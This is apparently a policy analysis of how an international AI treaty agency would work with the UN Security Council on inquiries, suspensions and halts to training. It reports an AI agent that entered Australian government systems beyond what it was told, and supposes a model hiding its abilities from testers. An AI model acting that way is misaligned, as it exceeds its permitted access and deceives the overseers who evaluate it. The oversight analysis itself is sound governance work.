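An agency could win some trust by publicly closing weak files, even those the Council had asked for. It could do that under an optional request or a mandatory file, but a binding order would require inspectors to carry out the Council's resolution with all its faults. The mandatory file therefore looks best, provided the agency has other ways to open an inquiry.

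### Three cases in the Council

Suppose that an AI agency exists, that its treaty provides for a mandatory file, and that the Council has the same members as in November 2026.

If foreign intelligence services discovered that a company was secretly training a very large model in a non-member state with no powerful ally, the Council would have to determine that there was a threat to peace before starting an inquiry. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from the Center on International Cooperation, notes that the Council has done little to work out when AI would amount to such a threat and has no regular access to technical experts. Latvia and Greece have since set up an informal expert group on emerging threats, which was due to meet for the first time that November.

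The Council could probably find the votes to start an inquiry. In October 2026, when it voted on whether to hold its meeting on Iran's nuclear programme, 11 members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. If the same 11 supported an inquiry and the other four abstained, it would pass with two votes to spare. The American vote is the least certain of the 11, because the United States opposes any global AI regulator. But the United States voted to refer Syria to the Court without having joined the Court itself, so it might support an inquiry into another country's AI.

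Time is a bigger problem, because even if the Council moved as fast as it did over Libya, the inspectors would probably arrive after the company had built its model. They could still find out how dangerous it was and who had copies, if the government let them in.

Now suppose that the same run takes place in the territory of a close ally of Russia, and that the Council votes as it did on Iran, eleven to two. That is enough to put the subject on the agenda, because a veto does not apply to procedural votes, but Russia's vote against would veto a request for an inquiry. The Council could hold a public debate, and the head of the agency could present the evidence, but nothing more would follow.

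Russia might instead allow the request in return for an exemption for its own companies, much as the United States did over Darfur. If one of those companies had supplied the chips or the engineers, the inspectors would lose some of their best evidence. The agency would probably do better to work around the Council. Without Russia's consent, it could examine the records of chip dealers, cloud companies and banks in its member states.

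Australia disclosed in September 2026 that an American company's AI agent had got into Australian government systems. In a case like this, if the country whose systems the agent entered had joined the treaty, it could invite the agency to examine them without involving the Council. But the company, in another country, would hold the records of what the agent was told to do and why it did something else.

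If the United States had not joined, only the Council could order it to produce those records, and the United States could veto the order even if the other fourteen members voted for it. It would not have to abstain, although its own company was involved. The affected government might not ask for an order at all, especially if it relied on the United States for its defence.

The Council is also badly suited to assigning blame. *Aware but Unwired* describes it as designed to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct can be traced to them. If an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, it is unclear whether anyone has threatened the peace. A duty to report incidents would be more useful in such cases. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Council for international reporting of serious safety incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily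 News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

### What the drafters could write into the clause

States are some way from drafting any of this. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI companies and international law, says there is no political appetite for an AI body as elaborate as the IAEA, and that the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 did not mention such a body. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

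A treaty creating the agency could not control what the Council puts in its resolutions, but it could set which requests the agency accepts. However, Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's duties under the Charter priority over its duties under other treaties. A Council order not to help with an inquiry would therefore override a state's treaty duty to help. Conditions in the treaty would protect the agency's decisions better than its access.

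The treaty could require the Council to refer situations rather than companies. For example, the Council could ask the agency to examine all large training runs in a country since a given date, but not one named developer. This would formally prevent the Council from singling out a rival's company, but it would help less in a country with only one developer, where a referral of the situation would in practice target that company. The treaty should also let inspectors follow a training run across borders into other member states.

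Under a ban on exemptions, the agency could either refuse any request that contained one, or accept the request and ignore the exemption. Refusal is simpler, but it would have required the Court to turn down both the Darfur and Libya referrals. Ignoring the exemption would allow that inquiry to go ahead in full, but the permanent member that had bargained for the exemption would probably veto the next request. A third option is to accept the request with its exemption, but require the agency to state what it could not examine and forbid it to declare that a run was within the limit when evidence was missing. That would not recover the evidence, but it would prevent the false assurance in the cloud company example.

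Guaranteed funding is easier to arrange, because the agency's members control their own contributions. They could set up a reserve for Council-directed inquiries, so that a new request did not take inspectors away from routine work. They could not make the UN pay, since the General Assembly controls the UN's budget. It would be a mistake to make every inquiry depend on UN money, because states that could not stop an inquiry in the Council could try to block its funding in the Assembly.

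The treaty could also set a deadline for the Council to respond if a country refused to admit inspectors. The deadline would not bind the Council, but the treaty could specify what happens once it passes. The Rome Statute does this for aggression with its six-month deadline, but an AI agency would need a much shorter one. In the 15-seat draft, a government accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

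After a similar deadline, members could be required to stop providing cloud services and repairs to the country concerned. The draft already presumes that they will not sell it AI chips. This requirement would prevent the Council from ending the matter by doing nothing, but it would not open the data centre, and it would depend on members keeping their commitments.

Finally, the agency should not depend on the Council to start inquiries. The table compares the alternatives.

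| Who starts the inquiry? | Who can block it? | Can it oblige a non-member state to admit inspectors? |
|---|---|---|
| The Council | One permanent member, or any seven members | Yes, if the resolution says so |
| A member state | Eight governments on the agency's council, under the 15-seat draft | No |
| The agency's own staff | The same eight, unless the treaty lets the staff act alone | No |
| The General Assembly | More than a third of the states voting | No |

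Member states would be the most natural source of requests, since they would hold most of the intelligence. They might also use requests to harass rivals. The 15-seat draft limits special inspections to 20 a year in any one country, though the executive council can change that number. Staff who could start inquiries themselves would be less open to suspicion of harassment, but governments might be reluctant to give inspectors the freedom that the Court's Prosecutor has. Neither a member's request nor a staff inquiry could get inspectors into a country that had not joined.

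No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and a request from the Assembly would show that the concern went beyond the great powers. But its recommendations on peace and security need two-thirds of the votes cast, and its majorities on AI vary widely. It approved the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2. In November 2026 one of its committees adopted a Russian resolution on AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, after Western states objected to its language on sharing technology, according to CNews. Committees need only a simple majority, and under the two-thirds rule the draft would have needed 91 votes. A request to investigate one country's AI would probably divide the Assembly at least as sharply. Even if it passed, the country could lawfully keep the inspectors out, because the Assembly can only recommend that it let them in.

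## Should an AI agency accept pauses imposed by the Council?

Suppose an AI agency has opened an inquiry into a company that may have trained a model above the treaty's limit. A government that wanted to protect the company would ask the Council to pause the inquiry, as Article 16 lets the Council do with ICC investigations. A government alarmed by the model would ask the Council to pause AI development. The first pause would help the company keep training and the second would force it to stop, so an agency could reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

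### Crisis talks and threats

The best reason to let the Council pause an inquiry is to protect crisis talks. Suppose inspectors plan to enter a data centre used by the Chinese army during a naval confrontation between China and the United States. The Chinese government suspects that American intelligence picked the site, and the two presidents are due to speak that week. The head of the agency is an expert on chips but has little idea whether an inspection might tip the confrontation into war. Without a suspension clause, he can either go ahead regardless or invent an excuse for a delay. A suspension clause would let him tell both governments to take the matter to the Council, and go ahead unless it votes to stop him.

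The Council has never suspended a live case at the Court, so this argument has not been tested directly. But a delay probably suits an inspection better than a criminal case. Putin's warrant would still stand after a year's deferral, so a deferral would be of limited use to him. An inspection put off for two weeks might cause much less trouble once the ships had gone home.

A clause allowing the Council to pause inquiries would also give an angry government an alternative to threats. A powerful member that disliked an inquiry could cut its contributions, stop selling chips to the countries that had voted for it, or leave. The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It lets a party withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, although it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements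 to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice, because members would need to react quickly if an outsider started building a large data centre, and the fastest construction so far took around four months. He also argues that governments are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. If so, delaying an inquiry by a few weeks could harm the agency less than losing a member.

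The Court's history gives this argument limited support, because a suspension clause is an outlet only for governments that expect to win the vote. In 2002 the United States vetoed the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia, and the other members then used Article 16 to settle the dispute with a request that expired. But the United States answered the warrants against Israeli leaders with sanctions. A deferral would have needed the consent of France and the United Kingdom, which are both members of the Court.

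### Would the clause persuade powerful states to join?

The Rome Statute has included a suspension clause, Article 16, since 1998, but the United States, China and Russia are all still outside the treaty. Some drafters might accept a similar clause mainly to attract the United States and China, because without them an AI agency could not inspect the most advanced developers. The United States signed the Rome Statute in 2000 and told the UN in May 2002 that it would not join. Two months later it obtained its first deferral under Article 16, which the Council renewed for another year, but it was no closer to joining after those two years.

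Article 16 may have reassured France and the United Kingdom, since both joined the Court and the final wording came largely from a British text. But France also used its right to exempt its nationals from the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes for up to seven years. It could do that without anyone's approval, which suggests that it did not think a clause requiring nine Council votes was enough.

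The United States had asked for much more at Rome, including suspensions with no time limit. Its refusal to join therefore shows that this concession was too small, but a larger one might have worked. The power to stop a case on its own would probably have satisfied it. An equivalent rule for AI would let the United States and China each block inspections of their own companies, leaving the agency little to inspect.

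The comparison is imperfect because the Court can imprison leaders and soldiers, whereas the main risk from an inspectorate is that it would expose secrets. A government might value a delay more if it needed time to remove military files from a building. However, the United States in 2026 objects to any global regulator, and a suspension clause would not resolve this.

### What happens while the inspectors wait

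If the Council had deferred Abd-Al-Rahman's trial for a year, witnesses might have died, but the crimes of 2003 and 2004 would not have changed. If the Council suspended an inspection of an AI company, the company would keep working, and the inspectors might return to a much more capable model than the one they had left.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has estimated how fast such progress happens. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, counted in the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) includes an estimate for software tasks set by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The length of task that the best models completed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024.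 When AISI included Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the newest models, the doubling time fell to four months.

If the time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow eightfold during a 12-month suspension. If, when the inspectors left, the best models could handle tasks that take an expert an hour, the best models a year later could handle tasks that take an expert a full working day.

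The general formula is 2^(m/d), where m is the length of the suspension and d is the doubling time, both in months. The result depends heavily on d.

| Doubling time | Where the estimate comes from | Growth in 12 months | Growth in six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | METR's software tasks, including Mythos Preview | 8 times | 27% |
| 4.7 months | AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, February 2026 | 5.9 times | 23% |
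| 8 months | AISI's earlier estimate, November 2025 | 2.8 times | 13% |

AISI says its curve is not a prediction. Its cybersecurity suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solved almost all of them, so AISI could no longer tell how much more they could do. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which made models look weaker than they were but kept the results comparable.

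*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. This uncertainty matters less here because the eightfold figure depends only on the doubling time.

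A more serious challenge is that the tasks may be unlike real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers and that ordinary research is messier. According to Naam, OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI show that the length of real tasks its models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

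Some evidence points the other way. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that forecast.

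An eightfold increase is therefore a fair estimate for well-defined tasks and probably too high for everyday research. The estimate is also for the best models anywhere, and a company under investigation might be behind them. A model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. But even on the slowest estimate in the table, the time horizon would almost triple during one suspension.

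Some dangerous abilities also arrive suddenly. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By 1 December two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulation, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). They succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. The simulation had no human defenders, and AISI tested the models without their usual safeguards, so real networks might be harder to break into. The newer of the two models needed just over five hours to solve a test that had taken five months to build, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The advance from the first simulation to the second took less than the 12 months that one Article 16 suspension lasts.

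An inquiry does not by itself stop a company from training, so the harm from suspending an inquiry depends on what the agency could do with its findings. If the agency could order a halt to training, suspending the inquiry would delay that halt too. A 12-month suspension would last nearly five times as long as METR's entire review at Anthropic, which the company had invited.

### Counting the votes for an American company

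Suppose the treaty copied Article 16 and the agency were investigating an American company. The investigation would continue unless the Council voted to suspend it, and the United States could not win that vote alone.

| Votes to suspend | Other votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | 14 against | The inquiry continues |
| The United States and 13 others | China against | The inquiry continues, because China has vetoed the suspension |
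| The United States and seven others | Seven abstentions | The inquiry continues, one vote short |
| The United States and eight others | Six abstentions | The agency must stop |

The United States could stop the inquiry if eight other members voted with it and no other permanent member voted against. Those votes might not be hard to find. If the 11 members that voted to hold the October 2026 meeting on Iran also supported the suspension, the result would depend on whether Russia or China used its veto.

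China seems the most likely to object to a pause, since an inquiry might embarrass an American competitor. But it might still agree, because it dislikes international bodies that investigate countries without their consent and might want a favour in return. Under a rule that required the Council's permission for each inquiry, like the 1994 draft of the Rome Statute, the United States could refuse without having to offer China anything.

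### A bargain between the United States and China

The most worrying use of the clause would be a deal in which the two leading AI powers suspended inquiries into each other. Both would have reasons to want it, because each would be letting inspectors see valuable code and would suspect the other of using the inspections to spy.

Under a copy of Article 16, the United States and China would need other countries' votes to pause an inquiry. Russia could plausibly join them, since the three have already issued the Shenzhen declaration together. They would then have three of the nine votes required. If France and the United Kingdom abstained, the other six would have to come from the ten elected members. France or the United Kingdom could also veto the pause. The clause would therefore force the United States and China to win over other countries in public. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues,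 either of them could block an inquiry alone, without a deal.

A mutual suspension might also last much longer than 12 months. Each government would have a reason to keep renewing the other's protection, because if the United States vetoed a renewal for Chinese companies, China would veto the one for American companies. Meanwhile the agency would go on inspecting everyone else, and countries such as Brazil and South Korea would be paying for a system that exempted the two countries that most needed inspection.

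The bargain has some merit if both governments would otherwise leave the treaty. A short mutual suspension during a crisis would keep their declared data centres under routine monitoring, while withdrawal would end it. This argument holds only if the suspension is brief and the monitoring continues.

### Immunity granted in advance

The Council could also defer inquiries that the agency had not yet opened, as it did for peacekeepers in Resolution 1422. For example, it might ask the agency to wait 12 months before investigating any company working under a military contract.

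Advance immunity for a group of companies is more dangerous than suspending an open inquiry, because it lets every company in the group plan a forbidden training run knowing that nobody will investigate for a year. A company whose inquiry is suspended has already made the decisions under investigation and knows that the inspectors will return. Companies outside the group could also gain immunity by signing a small military contract.

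The peacekeepers' work was at least mostly harmless, but a group of AI companies that governments wanted to protect in advance would probably include those building the most powerful systems.

### A narrower clause

Drafters who needed a suspension clause, perhaps because an important country insisted on one, could limit it much more tightly than Article 16.

| | Article 16 | Narrower clause |
|---|---|---|
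| How long does a suspension last? | 12 months | Six weeks |
| How often can the Council renew it? | Any number of times | Once |
| What can it cover? | Any investigation or prosecution, possibly including future ones | One named inquiry that the agency has already opened |
| What must the Council explain? | The Statute requires only a Chapter VII resolution | How the inquiry endangers peace |
| What work continues? | Unclear for new evidence | Monitoring and the preservation of evidence |
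| What must the suspect do? | Nothing | Keep its records and stop the training run in question |

A six-week pause should be long enough for a summit or a ceasefire negotiation. At the four-month doubling time, models' time horizons would grow by about 27% during the pause. The clause would need to protect peace talks only while an inspection was likely to disrupt them, even if the talks lasted for years. The limit on renewals would stop the United States and China from suspending inquiries into each other indefinitely. It would also make the clause less attractive to them, which is acceptable if a version allowing longer pauses would not have persuaded them to join.

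Each suspension should cover only one named inquiry, because the Council could use a broader one to shield a group. Referrals should instead cover whole situations, so that the Council cannot pick a target. Naming an inquiry in a public resolution would reveal that a company was under suspicion. The treaty could let the Council identify the inquiry by a file number, though journalists would probably work out which company it was. A government that wanted a suspension would have to accept the publicity.

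The Council would have to give reasons for a pause, stating what threat to peace it had found and how the inquiry made that threat worse. This would rule out a suspension whose only purpose was to protect a company's sales. Someone at the agency would have to check that the Council had given reasons, but not judge whether they were good. The Court has judges for this, whereas the 15-seat draft provides for a legal division but no judges. If the job fell to the executive council, the permanent members would have five of the 15 votes on whether their own request was valid. A small independent panel would be better.

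**Monitoring.** Monitoring is the most important part, because a lot of AI training can be done in a few weeks. At 18 hours a run, a cluster of 16,000 H100 chips could reach the draft treaties' limit more than 50 times in six weeks. At declared data centres, the 15-seat draft already provides for tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and heat, and checks in which the agency reruns a company's work to compare it with what the company declared. All of this should continue while the special inquiry is paused.

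Hidden sites are harder to monitor during a suspension because they have no cameras. The draft lets officials watch a suspected site for up to a day before inspectors get in, and the clause could let them keep watching until the suspension ended. The government concerned might find this as provocative as an inspection, and the clause would then do less to help the talks.

**A halt to the suspected activity.** If the Council told the inspectors to wait, the treaty could require the company to wait too. This would combine the two kinds of pause at one site and remove most of the harm that the eightfold calculation describes. It would also discourage governments from asking for a suspension, since their company would lose time. The draft treaty has a method for checking a halt, used where the agency cannot verify what chips are doing. The owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm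 that they stay off. Inspectors can do this without seeing any code, which would ease the fear of spying.

The pause would expire after six weeks, and the inspectors would go back without another vote, as the Court's Prosecutor can resume work after a deferral. The clause would cover only inquiries already open, so the Council could not use it to promise immunity in advance.

Even with these limits, the Council could order UN members not to cooperate with the inspectors. That order would need the same nine votes and no veto. The Council could therefore get most of the effect of a 12-month suspension without the agency's consent, whether the treaty had a narrow clause, a broad one or none. The agency could still study evidence it already held, use satellite images and publish what it knew. A narrow clause would at least give governments that wanted only a short delay a less damaging way to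 get it.

If an AI agency can persuade the leading AI states to join without a clause letting the Council suspend its work, it should leave the clause out, because its own staff can delay an inspection by a few days for safety or diplomacy. The reason to include one is the possibility of a crisis that nobody at the agency should have to judge, and a narrow clause would cover that.

### What the Council can already order AI developers to do

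The Security Council can already demand a pause in AI development from any UN member, so an AI treaty doesn't need a clause giving it that power. The Council would first have to find a threat to peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. Article 40 then lets it call on the parties concerned to accept provisional measures, which are meant to keep a situation from getting worse without deciding who is right. For example, the Council could ask a government to stop one training run for 60 days while experts examined the model.

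If the government refused, the Council could use Article 41, which covers measures short of armed force, including the "complete or partial interruption of economic relations". It could forbid all countries to sell the government AI chips, rent it computing power or lend money to its developers. The Council addresses its orders to governments, which would have to impose them on companies through their own laws.

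The Council has used these powers in this way against Iran. In July 2006, acting under Article 40, it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, including research and development, and asked the IAEA to report within a month on whether Iran had complied. Iran refused. In December the Council ordered the suspension under Article 41 and banned trade that would help the programme. Iran went on enriching for years, and stopped producing its more highly enriched uranium only in January 2014, after negotiating a deal with the leading powers. So the Council can lawfully order a country to stop developing a technology, but a country determined to continue may put up with sanctions for a long time.

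The Council has yet to settle when AI threatens peace, and the Center on International Cooperation says that the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated AI body. The Council also has no inspectors of its own for data centres, whereas over Iran it could rely on the IAEA. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists what a halt would need, including a register of chips, checks on who buys them, and hardware that will not run beyond a set amount of computation or without a licence. It warns that rules without enforcement are ignored. Without something like an AI agency, the Council could order a pause but would struggle to find out whether anyone had obeyed.

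### Why the veto protects the leading developers

The 2006 order to stop did not target a permanent member. If the Council tried to stop a training run at an American or Chinese company, the company's home state could veto the resolution, because permanent members need not abstain from Chapter VII votes that concern them.

The Council could therefore order a halt most easily in countries well behind the leaders. A halt there might do some good, for instance by stopping a dangerous project in a country with weak safety rules. But the United States and China would remain free to continue, and other governments would suspect them of using the Council to keep their lead.

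The veto would no longer be an obstacle if the United States and China had already agreed to stop. The Council could then help keep other countries from catching up by extending the deal to all UN members within days, without waiting for each parliament to ratify a treaty. The Council did something similar in 2015, when it unanimously endorsed the nuclear deal that Iran had negotiated with six powers and the European Union.

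Ending the halt could then be difficult. If the resolution had no expiry date, only another resolution could lift it, and one permanent member could veto that. Suppose in 2030 scientists agreed that larger models were safe, and the United States and China wanted to start training them. Russia could keep the halt in force by voting no, and might want to if it was behind in AI. Governments could not escape the halt by withdrawing, as they can from most treaties. Finke gives the UN Charter as an example of an agreement with no provision for ending it.

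An expiry date would avoid that problem, but Finke notes that if developers expected a limit to end on a known date, they could spend the time preparing to train as soon as it did. Lobbyists could also focus their efforts on that date. Finke still recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when governments could safely relax the limits. The Council would be poorly suited to that task because it would need a new vote for each adjustment.

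An AI agency might need to adjust a limit on computing power often. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* explains that better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, so any fixed limit soon becomes too generous. Finke similarly argues that a cap on computing power slows AI development without stopping it, because training data and algorithms keep improving.

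### The agency's power to halt training

The 15-seat draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the agency the power to halt training. A government that discovered a training run above the limit would have to stop it, report it and wait for the agency's permission to resume. If the agency saw worrying abilities or behaviour in a medium-sized run, between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, it could order a pause on that run, or on a whole class of similar runs, "until they deem it safe".

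An order to a whole class of training runs could be drastic. If one company's model learned to hide its abilities from testers, the agency could stop every run in the world that used the same training method. The draft sets no time limit for such an order and does not require a finding that anyone has broken the treaty. It also does not specify whether the director-general could issue the order alone or the executive council would have to vote. A government that objected could use the general dispute procedure, which ends at the executive council.

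The agency would know more than the Council, because it would already have the code and perhaps a copy of the model. The Council usually learns about a danger from governments that have their own interests in how it responds. The agency could also act much faster.

| | The Council, under the Charter | The agency, under the 15-seat draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can it order to stop? | Any UN member | Countries that have joined the treaty |
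| What must it find first? | A threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression | Worrying signs in a training run it is monitoring |
| Who can block an order? | One permanent member, or any seven members | Eight governments, if the executive council decides |
| When does the order end? | When the resolution says, or when the Council votes to lift it | When the agency considers the run safe |

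The agency is better suited than the Council to stop a particular training run in a member state. Neither the United States nor China could veto its order, and deciding whether a model is deceiving its testers depends on technical evidence. The Council would be better placed to act against a country outside the treaty, where the agency would have no authority.

The main argument against giving the agency this power is that a few officials could stop work worth billions of dollars on evidence the public could not see. They might be wrong, and rival governments would press them to stop each other's companies. One safeguard would be to have staff orders lapse after 30 days unless the executive council confirmed them, as the draft does with the director-general's urgent changes to the training limit.

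That safeguard would let a dangerous run resume if the executive council could not agree, or if fewer than ten of its 15 members turned up, since the draft requires ten for a valid vote. The opposite rule would keep the run stopped until a majority voted to release it, which would leave a company idle if the governments were deadlocked. Singapore's compromise settled a similar choice for the Court, but the stakes are different here. If the council is deadlocked over pausing an inquiry, the inspectors should carry on, because an unnecessary inspection does little harm. A mistaken pause on training wastes money and time, but a mistaken release could put a dangerous model beyond anyone's control. This favours keeping the run stopped during a deadlock, provided that the staff must publish their reasons and retest the model at short, fixed intervals.

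Whether or not it accepted pauses, the agency would depend on governments to enforce its orders. If a member ignored one, the executive council could call for sanctions or recommend the cyberattacks and military strikes that the draft allows as a last resort. The draft justifies such strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, even before any attack has occurred, but many governments reject that reading. A Security Council resolution would settle whether force was lawful, but the United States and China could each veto one aimed at themselves. Against either of them, the agency would have to rely on its findings, any sanctions other members were willing to impose, and the two governments' fear of each other.
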